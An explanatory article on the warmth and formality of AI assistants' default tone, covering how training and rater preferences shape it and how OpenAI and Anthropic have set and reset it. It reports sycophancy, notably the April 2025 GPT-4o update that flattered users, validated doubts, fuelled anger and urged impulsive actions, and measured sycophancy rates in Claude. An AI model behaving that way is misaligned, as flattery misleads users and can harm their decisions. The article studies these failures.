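# Warm or formal: choosing and training the default tone of AI assistants

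## What warmth and formality are, and where training sets them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it and that companies then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. An assistant can present the same facts in a chatty, stiff, tender or flat tone. Its default tone is the one it uses when neither the user nor the company deploying it has asked for a particular one. Developers set this default partly on purpose and partly as a by-product of other training choices. Some users have complained that assistants are too warm, and others that they are too formal.

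Warmth and formality are separate properties of a text, so those complaints are not opposite ends of one scale. An assistant can be too warm and too formal at once, as a gushing letter from a bank can be.

### Warmth as perceived intent

Psychologists use "warmth" in a fairly precise sense that comes from the stereotype content model. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) proposed that stereotypes of social groups vary along two main dimensions, warmth and competence, and that many groups score high on one and low on the other. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) gave an evolutionary explanation for the two dimensions. People who meet a stranger have to judge first whether the stranger means well or ill, and then whether the stranger can act on that intent. In their account, warmth is perceived intent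 and includes friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality. Competence is perceived ability and includes intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. This leaves open whether the model has any intentions, and two users can disagree about how warm the same reply is. Warmth and competence can also vary separately, so a user may find an assistant kind but not very capable.

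### Formality and register

A register is the variety of language people choose for a situation. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) follows the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad in tying register to the communication's purpose, audience, mode (speech or writing) and circumstances of production. Formality varies with register, and a formal text uses impersonal, polished, socially distant language.

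Linguists have no agreed definition of formality, as *Out of Style* (2025), a paper on how wording affects search-assisted models, points out. *Formal Adequacy Index (based on Polish-language material)* (2026) separates the formality observable in a text from the formality that the context leads people to expect. When people complain that a reply is "too formal", they mean that it is more formal than they expected in that context. The tone that suits a question about probate law may sound absurd to someone asking what to cook.

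Researchers estimate observed formality by counting features. The early "F-score", which *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (2015) describes, uses only parts of speech. It compares the share of deictic words, which depend on the situation for their meaning ("I", "here", "now"), with the share of words that do not. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) gives a language model a cruder rule for labelling sentences:

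- Slang, emojis, interjections or grammatical errors put a sentence at level 0.
- Failing those, contractions, abbreviations or direct address put it at level 1.
- Failing those too, hedging phrases, passive verbs or nominalisations (nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "utilisation") put it at level 2.

Under this rule, a sentence containing "you" can't reach the top level, which would make it hard for any assistant talking to a user to count as fully formal. The index for Polish is more general. It puts each feature's count on a common scale, weights it and combines the results. The choice of features then depends on the language and the type of text, and using a common scale doesn't show that a given feature measures formality.

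### One reply in four versions

Suppose a user writes that a blood test result is three days late and asks whether that means bad news. The four illustrative replies below give the same information and advice.

| | Casual | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | Ugh, waiting's the worst, and I'm sorry you're going through it. A late result doesn't tell you if it's good or bad news; labs run behind all the time. Give the clinic a call today and ask when it'll be ready. | I am sorry that you are still waiting; such uncertainty is hard to bear. A delay does not indicate whether a result is favourable, and laboratories frequently run behind schedule. I would encourage you to telephone the clinic today and to request an expected date. |
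| **Cold** | Late doesn't mean good or bad. Labs run behind all the time. Call the clinic today and ask when it'll be ready. | A delay does not indicate whether a result is favourable. Laboratories frequently run behind schedule. Patients should telephone the clinic today and request an expected date. |

The replies on the right have no contractions and use "telephone" instead of "call", and those in the bottom row don't acknowledge the wait. People discussing tone tend to overlook the cold-casual reply because they often use "informal" and "friendly" interchangeably.

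The two axes also separate in real writing, though less cleanly. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, built a game in which the player works in human resources at a fictional company and handles five awkward situations by email, such as refusing a new engineer a private office without making him unhappy with the job. They analysed over 600 emails by people and models. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each paragraph on two scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each email. The empathy scale ran from cold and uncompromising to warm and accommodating, which is close enough to warmth to stand in for it here. The formality scale ran from blunt or highly informal to polished and corporate.

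Most model-written emails scored high on both empathy and formality. The human-written emails varied more. Some were kind and formal, some were kind and casual, and some were neither kind nor formal. One player's email read "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem" and scored 1.0 on both scales. Another, which opened with "Dear Dave" and told a new father that the company would make no exception for him, scored 1.0 for empathy and 4.0 for formality. When models rewrote human drafts, the two scores rose by different amounts. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 5.0 points of empathy and 1.8 of formality. In others, GPT-4o added 3.5 and 4.2, and Qwen 3 added 4.9 and 5.3.

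So warmth and formality can vary separately, but we can't tell from this sample how independent they are. Hardly any emails were both formal and cold, perhaps partly because the instructions for the private-office scenario asked for "a warm, professional email". The ratings were also checked on only four emails, which two people and the model all rated. The paper reports their agreement on formality as 0.429 in its text but 0.578 in its table, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

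### What warmth is easily confused with

Perceived empathy is how understood or cared for the reader feels. "Great to hear from you! Happy to help!" is friendly, but a user who has just described three days of worry would hardly feel understood. *Out of Style* defines politeness as showing consideration for others and scores it with a different classifier from the one it uses for formality. "Please allow five working days. Thank you for your patience" is polite but not warm.

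A human-like tone is wording typical of a particular person speaking rather than an impersonal source. The "you problem" email has a human-like tone but no kindness. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user when the facts do not support it. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of France and adds that it is probably London. Answering "That is correct" would be sycophantic but not warm. A warm reply could still tell the user that the capital is Paris.

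In practice, these properties tend to occur together. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that warm phrasing in human writing often comes with a reluctance to contradict, and that a model trained on warm phrasing would learn both. Their warmer models did make more factual errors.

Politeness theory gives a reason to expect this. Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) builds a general model of polite speech from a study of Tamil, English and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. The model centres on face, a person's public self-image. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish not to be imposed on. An assistant that regularly corrects and advises people can hardly avoid threatening both, since contradicting people threatens their positive face and advising them threatens their negative face. Positive politeness softens the threat by showing liking and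 common ground, through sympathy, compliments, jokes and a search for agreement. Negative politeness softens it by keeping a respectful distance, through hedges, apologies and impersonal phrasing. Brown and Levinson count both "polite friendliness and polite formality" as politeness. Several devices of negative politeness, including hedges and nominalisations, are features that *Casual as an Anchor* treats as marks of formality. A formal reply can therefore be considerate, even if a reader who hoped for friendliness finds it cold. Other scholars dispute whether the model holds in every culture.

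### The register that models fall into

When given no setting, models write fairly formally. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. They framed the task as a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and included a neutral version with no setting. Each model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The researchers measured how formal that reasoning was by counting Latinate words, long words, nominalisations, passive verbs and phrases that cite a source ("according to"). They also counted contractions, which lowered the formality score.

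School essays were the most formal and vlog scripts the least. The neutral version was similar in formality to the essays and news articles. The Reddit and vlog versions had five to ten times as many contractions as the neutral version, which had the most hedges ("perhaps", "seems"), up to 1.81% of all words on the life-expectancy question. On a measure of difference in word use that runs from 0 for identical texts to 1, the neutral and news versions were 0.07 to 0.12 apart, while the vlog version was 0.18 to 0.30 from the formal group.

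This was reasoning about countries under an instruction to pick a winner, so ordinary chat replies may differ. The topic also affected word length, as questions about democracy and life expectancy drew roughly 60% more long words than questions about vibes. But other evidence points the same way. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) cites a survey of 44 studies in which AI text was consistently more formal and impersonal than human text, although only 15 looked at more than one family of models. Nieth and colleagues had seven open models imitate five kinds of English and compared the results with human samples on 67 features of vocabulary and grammar. No model matched the human pattern in any of the five. In imitated conversation, every model was less "involved" than real speakers, meaning that its language was geared more to conveying information and less to personal interaction.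 All the models used longer words than people did in every register, and nearly all used more nominalisations.

### Where training sets the tone

Some of this formality predates any decision about tone. Models first learn from a large general collection of text, and *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a study of how models express obligation, describes such collections as heavy in formal, edited prose and short of everyday speech and writing. But these collections cannot be the whole explanation. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compared base models, which have had only this first training, with models trained further as assistants. A base version of LLaMA 3.1 matched human stylistic variation best overall, while an assistant version of GPT-3.5 failed badly on some texts and gave them all much the same style. The later training probably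 causes much of this narrowing in style. Tone enters at three points in that training and at a fourth after it ends.

**Fine-tuning on example responses.** Developers collect prompts with example answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The model picks up the manner of the examples along with their content. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to be warmer, using real conversations in which each response was replaced with a warmer version meant to keep its content. Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off. Their recipe for warmth included informal register alongside empathy, inclusive pronouns and validating language, so it probably made the models less formal as well as warmer, and the results don't test writing that is both warm and formal.

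**Comparisons by raters.** The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which scores each reply, to these choices. They assume that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(B's score − A's score)). Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

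Training can amplify a small preference at this stage. Suppose two replies have the same content and 60% of raters choose the warmer one. The fitted gap in score is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the standard set-up, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the warmer reply by e^(0.41/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58, so a model that initially wrote the two versions equally often would end up writing the warmer one 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the other. Real training stops short of the optimum and rewards many things besides tone, so the figure only illustrates the mechanism.

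**Automated judges.** Automated judges include reward models and language models that follow written instructions to compare or score replies in place of a person. They cost less and work faster than human raters, and training passes on whatever tone they favour just as it passes on human raters' tastes, even if no human shares that preference. The choice of judge affects which tone is favoured. In the workplace emails, Nguyen and colleagues found that weaker judge models preferred blunter messages and stronger ones more tactful messages.

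The **system prompt** is text that the deploying company places ahead of the conversation, such as an instruction to be brief and professional. It changes no weights and takes effect at once. Instructions about style have limits. When Nguyen and colleagues asked a Qwen 3 model to rewrite model-written emails to score 1 out of 7 on both empathy and formality, it failed until they showed it human examples to copy. If the prompt doesn't mention tone, training determines it. Rudnicka and Juzek gave six models the same essay prompts and the same bland system prompt, which didn't mention style. The rate of contractions ranged from about 1,200 per million words in one model to over 30,000 in another.

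## How developers have set and reset the default tone

Several AI developers now publish documents describing how their models should behave, which *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) calls "model specs". OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has its Model Spec, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a constitution. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). These documents are the closest thing to a written decision on default tone, but they only set a target, which models can miss. Since early 2025, OpenAI has had to correct ChatGPT both for flattering people and for sounding cold.

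### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", under the heading "Be approachable". Users and deploying companies could override this style, as they could most of the document.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wanted the assistant to be warm without flattering users. For people who ask for criticism, it should be "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one worked example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. OpenAI approves a reply that calls the poem fun, suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. OpenAI rejects another reply that is about as friendly because it doesn't mention the syllable pattern.

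In other examples from that version, OpenAI rejects stiff replies. When a user says the Earth is flat, the approved reply gives the scientific consensus and asks why the user brought it up, while the rejected one opens with "I apologize, but I cannot agree". When a user asks whether taking fentanyl twice a week is bad, OpenAI approves a plain account of the risks with a suggestion to see a doctor or join a support group, and rejects a reply in which the assistant "cannot in good conscience" endorse it. The rejected replies also moralise, so the examples don't show how much formality alone mattered. But OpenAI evidently didn't think a distant tone made a correction safer. It also preferred conversational expressions of doubt, such as "I think" and "I'm not sure", to percentages.

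The October 2025 version had a section on dependence, headed "Respect real-world ties". Under it, the model was to support people's connections with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself.

A year later OpenAI removed most of the style guidance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to people's preferences. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. Professionalism therefore depends on the setting and doesn't require formal wording. Human agency means strengthening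 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is relevant to users' dependence on assistants.

The rule against telling people what they want to hear remained in place. A user can ask for a one-sided case, but the model shouldn't make one unless asked.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI deleted "kindness" and whole sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious", and he objects to the deletions. OpenAI described this as removing style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks these were never matters of style and would have given them more authority. He finds the new Spec otherwise much like the old one, and describes it as a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

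Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, lists warmth among the traits the company hopes Claude has, along with curiosity, calm, directness, openness and courage. Claude may adapt its tone to the setting while its values stay the same. Anthropic wants Claude to be diplomatic in telling the truth, but not at the truth's expense, and regards it as cowardice to give deliberately vague answers to placate people. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, explicitly linked this honesty to warmth. She described telling people something hard to hear, without being harsh, as a way of caring for them.

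Anthropic's guidance on professionalism also concerns conduct more than wording. Claude should consider what a conscientious and effective professional would do in its place. Anthropic also asks Claude not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

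These ideas go back at least to *Claude's Character*, a June 2024 post in which Anthropic described how it trained for such traits. The model wrote several answers to a message and ranked them by how well they fitted the traits, and Anthropic trained on those rankings. One trait combined a wish for warm relationships with a reminder that Claude can't develop deep or lasting feelings for people. Anthropic added that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a bad trait for a model to have. Human raters don't need to compare the answers, which keeps their taste for flattery from influencing the tone, but the tone then depends on how the model interprets the traits.

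Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agree on flattery, and both discourage unhealthy dependence, but their approaches to warmth have diverged. Anthropic specifies warmth as part of a character, whereas OpenAI used to specify it as a style and now mostly leaves style to people's preferences. OpenAI's methods for measuring those preferences therefore have more influence on the model's tone. Praise is hard to handle this way because it is partly style and partly a judgement about someone's work. A model that learns that a user likes hearing "great start" could treat the phrase as a stylistic preference and keep using it even when the work is poor.

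Neither company's models fully meet its own standard. Constantin quotes OpenAI as admitting that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Willison (2026) quotes figures showing sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In both areas people may well be hoping for reassurance, and the facts needed to contradict them are often missing.

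### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Within weeks of writing warmth into its Spec, OpenAI learned how much damage a preference signal could do. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The next update began rolling out on 24 April 2025 and reached all users the following day.

The updated model was far too agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had decided that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the full rollback took about 24 hours.

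OpenAI published two explanations. The first, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had been trying to make the default personality feel more intuitive but "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which usually record how a reply felt when the user read it. A user might click thumbs-up when the model encourages them to quit their job and regret quitting months later, but the training data would contain only the first reaction.

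OpenAI described the mechanism in its second explanation, about three days later. During training, it scores the model's responses with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec and is liked by users. What the model learns depends on how these signals are weighted. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

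A made-up example shows how that can happen without anyone altering the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.2 points above an agreeable one, while the new thumbs signal scores the agreeable reply 0.6 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, the frank reply wins by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12. If it has 30%, the agreeable reply wins by 0.04. The thumbs signal appears harmless until its weight passes 25%, when training starts to push the model towards agreement.

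In its first account, OpenAI blamed only short-term feedback. In its second, it also mentioned changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in combination. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It called this second explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. The feedback explanation is plausible, and OpenAI was well placed to judge, but the size of the signal's contribution is unknown.

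OpenAI's failure to catch the problem is better documented. Its automated evaluations and A/B test both looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test appeared to like the new model. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and A/B test than to the staff's impressions.

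It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The episode shows a problem with setting tone by asking users. Real users tested the model and their approval was apparently sincere, but their feedback didn't measure whether the model was being honest with them.

### GPT-5 and the complaint of coldness

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and presented it as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o. It also removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that the new model was cold, curt or lifeless, and some wrote about GPT-4o as a companion they had lost. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

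On 15 August OpenAI announced on X that it was making GPT-5 warmer and friendlier because of feedback that it "felt too formal". The change was meant to be subtle, adding small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", which OpenAI distinguished from flattery. The company said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous GPT-5 personality.

OpenAI seems to have used "formal" to mean something closer to "cold". It could have made GPT-5 less formal with contractions and shorter words, but it chose to add compliments, which add warmth without changing the register much. A complaint that a model is too formal may be about its register or its lack of warmth, and a developer who misreads it can fix the wrong problem.

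OpenAI's sycophancy claim is narrow. The company compared the warmer GPT-5 with the GPT-5 of a week earlier, and its announcement gave no test items, scores or sample sizes. A test that checks whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure could easily miss a habit of opening with "Good question". Anthropic's classifier, which checks whether praise is proportional to merit, would count such openings as a fault if the model used them regardless of the question. Still, complimenting a question does far less harm than agreeing with a delusion, and OpenAI may have been right that the update did not bring back the behaviour seen in April.

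Other users objected to the warmer GPT-5 because they had liked the plainer manner and didn't want a compliment before each answer. Within four months, users had complained to OpenAI that ChatGPT's default tone was too flattering, then too cold, then too friendly.

### The changes since

OpenAI kept adjusting its models' default tone. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, had a quick-answering version, Instant, that OpenAI described as warmer by default and more conversational. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.3 Instant, partly to correct the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant, which it said could be "cringe" because the model made unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings. A calm person may find it condescending when an assistant tells them to take a breath, even though the language is caring. Making the model warmer would have made this problem worse, because the warmth was misplaced.

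OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from people who preferred its warmth and conversational style had influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It is hard to tell from that figure whether the previous summer's protest came from a tiny minority. Most users don't pay for ChatGPT and couldn't choose GPT-4o after August, and those who could had to select it over a newer default. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people.

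OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. The company's early improvements to GPT-5.5 were mostly about accuracy, according to *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026), but in late June it made the Instant version more conversational. The update was also supposed to make the model better at handling several requirements at once and at understanding the goal behind a question. *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (Mirchandani, 2026) adds better advice to the list and describes the model as ChatGPT's default. Because these changes came together, users who liked the new version may have been responding to the better advice and not to the tone.

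Meanwhile, users had gained controls for adjusting the tone. In *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, Komando (2026) dates these controls to December 2025 and says that most people have never opened them. If that is right, most people still get the default tone.

Users have continued to complain about the default tone. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reports that some users find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although the writer's own five tests did not support this. Casual language has also drawn criticism. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reports that the writer and others had noticed more swearing.

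### What complaints can show

The complaints of April and August 2025 both led OpenAI to act, but they were different kinds of evidence. In April, users posted replies in which ChatGPT endorsed bad ideas. One authentic reply of that kind proves that the model can do this, however many users minded. Public complaints are a good way to find such failures, including ones that averages hide, and OpenAI's A/B test had missed this one.

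The claim in August was that the default should be warmer, which depends on what most users want. Posts can't settle that, because people who are content with a tone rarely write about it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI. If one in 10,000 complained, there would be 50,000 complaints, enough to fill the forums for weeks. That number could arise if 1% of users disliked the new tone and one in 100 of those posted about it, or if half disliked it and one in 5,000 of those posted.

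The August complaints were about more than tone. People had lost a familiar model overnight, and some were attached to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that GPT-5 had seemed less capable on launch day because of a fault in the system that chose between its faster and slower versions. Users annoyed by weak answers might well have called the model cold. Some users may also have been objecting to the change itself. If OpenAI had moved from a plain default to a gushing one, other users would probably have complained about losing the plain one.

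OpenAI may have been right to restore GPT-4o, since a small group can have a strong and legitimate interest, and bringing back an optional model had little effect on everyone else. Changing the default for hundreds of millions of people on the same evidence is harder to justify, because users who had been satisfied with the old tone got the new one too.

OpenAI has tried asking people more systematically how its models should behave. By February 2025, around 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in its pilot studies, but OpenAI said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. It later started a research effort called collective alignment to gather a wider range of views on defaults. In describing that effort, OpenAI concedes that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, but also says that "the defaults of a model are powerful".

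Surveying a broader sample would include contented users who don't volunteer feedback, but it wouldn't solve the problem in April, when people liked what they saw at first. To address that, a developer would have to randomly assign users to a warm or formal tone, keep the content the same, and survey them again weeks later, once they knew whether the advice was good.

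## What human raters reward

Short of such a trial, the largest body of evidence on tone is preference data, which record the reply a rater chose from two or more replies to the same prompt. These data support the view that raters want warmth in some settings, but not in others. Developers often assume that raters want warmth, and the compliments OpenAI added to GPT-5 fit that assumption. The evidence on casual language is even more mixed.

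Four collections matter most here. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, type any prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. PRISM records the choices of about 1,500 people from 75 countries, who were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic collected annotators' choices between replies to train a helpful and harmless assistant. The Reddit collection differs from the others because forum users wrote the replies and upvotes determine which one counts as preferred.

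### A score for human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, tested whether people prefer replies that sound human. Their score, HumT, compares how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is to follow "It said". GPT-2, an early language model, supplies the probabilities:

HumT = ln [ (P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)) / P("It said" + text) ]

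The researchers average each probability over 100 runs and use only the first 300 characters of the text.

As a made-up example, suppose GPT-2 gives "He said Hello!" and "She said Hello!" a probability of 3 in a million each, and "It said Hello!" 4 in a million. The ratio of the first two combined to the third is 6/4, or 1.5, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 0.41. A positive score means that the text is more typical of a particular person. Computer code would be more likely after "It said", so its score would be negative.

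In practice, pronouns (especially "I") and warm wording raise the score, while long words and analytical language lower it. Four students who were familiar with the project labelled samples of text as human-like or not. They agreed substantially with one another, and the texts they labelled human-like had higher scores.

Cheng and colleagues built similar scores for other impressions by changing the opening phrase. The warmth score compares speakers such as "the friend" and "the mentor" with "the enemy" and "the dictator", and the status score compares "He commanded" with "He pleaded". In model-written replies, human-like tone correlated at 0.87 with social closeness, −0.80 with status, 0.47 with femininity and 0.45 with warmth. So replies that sound like a particular person also tend to sound like someone close and of low status, but the link with warmth is only moderate. GPT-2 computed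 all these scores from the same 300 characters, so the method may account for some of the correlation.

### A slight preference for less human-like replies

Across more than 400,000 examples in five collections, the preferred replies were on average less human-like, less warm, more distant and higher in status. The gap in human-likeness was largest in PRISM, where the mean score was about 0.04 for preferred replies and 0.08 for the others. (The paper's text swaps these two means.) Exponentiating the scores gives about 1.04 and 1.08, so the preferred replies were roughly 4% less human-like.

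Greetings were an exception. The preferred replies to them were 3% more human-like, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A 4% difference is small, and tone may not be the cause. The paired replies answered the same prompt but usually came from different models. In one example, where a user asks how to make some code asynchronous, the losing reply, from LLaMA-13B, opens with "No problem, I can help you with that!", and the winning reply, from an early Claude model, goes straight to the methods. In another, the losing reply falsely gives the model's age as 30. Raters may have picked the more capable or more truthful model. Two of the five collections are also weak evidence of what people want from an assistant, because a model supplied the judgements in one and the other was the Reddit collection. HumT covers only the first 300 characters, so it mostly measures how replies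 open.

Cheng and colleagues then trained a model, DumT, to sound less human. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs of replies in which raters had preferred the less human-like one, using a method that learns directly from chosen and rejected replies. Participants in the United States compared DumT with the original model on 500 prompts where DumT was noticeably less human-like. They preferred DumT on 40% of the prompts and the original on 36%, with no winner on the rest.

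That difference was not significant either, so the safest conclusion is that the researchers removed much of the human-like tone without a clear loss of approval. Even the four-point lead might have come from something other than the change in tone. A control model trained on 500 preference pairs chosen without regard to tone also beat the original on a standard benchmark, and participants never compared DumT with that control.

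The participants' comments are more informative than the totals. Some liked the original for being "friendly" or "personable", while others found it wordy. One complained of "bestie vibes" when the original answered a question about why the sky is blue by starting with "What a great question!" When a user asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, the original began with condolences, and one participant wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". These people objected to padding and to feelings they thought the model couldn't have, but they weren't asking for a stiff manner. When the researchers simply instructed a model to sound less human, raters disliked the results, which often seemed "mechanical" or "robotic".

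### Cheerful replies on Chatbot Arena

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 analysis by LMArena, the group behind Chatbot Arena, suggests the opposite. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted replies into five levels by tone. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 63.7% of votes, and positive replies did so in 58.6%. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative, including a narrow loss to very negative replies. Arena attributes that loss to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asks for an insult.

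These percentages don't account for other differences between the replies. To separate the effects, LMArena fitted a regression that estimated each model's strength alongside the effects of length, formatting, emojis and tone. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. LMArena doesn't give the units, so we can't convert these into win rates, but if all the features are on the same scale, length mattered about eight times as much as a very positive tone. When LMArena left length and formatting out of the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.042, so controlling for them removes about a third of the tone's apparent benefit.

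Even small coefficients can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. After LMArena adjusted for style and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

The tone labels also mix manner with content. LMArena's example of a very negative reply tells a user that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. The reply is blunt but correct. If voters mark down replies like this, they may be reacting to being contradicted as much as to the tone.

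### How both results can hold

Cheerfulness and human-like tone are different properties. "Here are five great ideas!" is cheerful but could come from a brochure, while "I'm honestly not sure, sorry" sounds like a person without being cheerful. The prompts also differed, because PRISM's participants often discussed religion or politics, where an overly cheerful or opinionated reply can annoy people.

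The models had also changed. The Arena votes that Cheng and colleagues used date from 2023, when many losing replies came from small models that opened with pleasantries and then answered badly. By 2025, some highly ranked models had an enthusiastic style. In either period, votes that seemed to favor or penalize a tone could have reflected the quality of the models that used it.

A made-up case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one in 70% of votes and tone makes no difference. The strong model is cheerful in 80% of its replies and the weak one in 20%. When exactly one reply in a pair is cheerful, it comes from the strong model 94% of the time, so cheerful replies win about 68% of those votes. If the two models' rates of cheerfulness were swapped, cheerful replies would win only about 32%. LMArena's 63.7% and the 4% gap in PRISM are not adjusted for differences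 in model strength. LMArena's regression adjusts for them and still finds a small advantage for positive replies.

### Forum users and annotators

Cheng and colleagues and LMArena chose in advance what to measure, whereas Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, identified features from the data. For each pair of replies, they represented each reply's meaning as a list of numbers and subtracted one list from the other. They used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to break these differences down into 32 recurring features per collection, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, with length held constant.

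Different groups of raters wanted nearly opposite registers:

- On Reddit, slang or informal language raised the win rate by 7 percentage points, and answering with a joke instead of advice raised it by 3.
- In HH-RLHF, a neutral tone free of profanity raised it by 14 points.
- In PRISM, a neutral, formal tone that avoided inflammatory or partisan language raised it by 9 points.

Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 response pairs from each collection for the same features. Raters were more likely to prefer a response with flippant jokes on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, and less likely to in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, but PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison.

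The Reddit result is the least relevant to assistants. A joke can earn upvotes by entertaining readers who never needed the advice, while someone alone with an assistant usually wants an answer.

HH-RLHF's annotators disliked jokes and profanity, but they also disliked coldness. Replies that ended with a courteous question such as "Anything else?" had a win rate 8 points higher. The win rate was 5 points lower for replies that failed to acknowledge a user's thanks, and also for those that avoided expressing emotions or moral judgements. PRISM's raters wanted the model to keep a neutral tone and still engage. Refusing to give any view on a controversial topic lowered a reply's win rate by 14 points, while asserting a firm opinion lowered it by 8.

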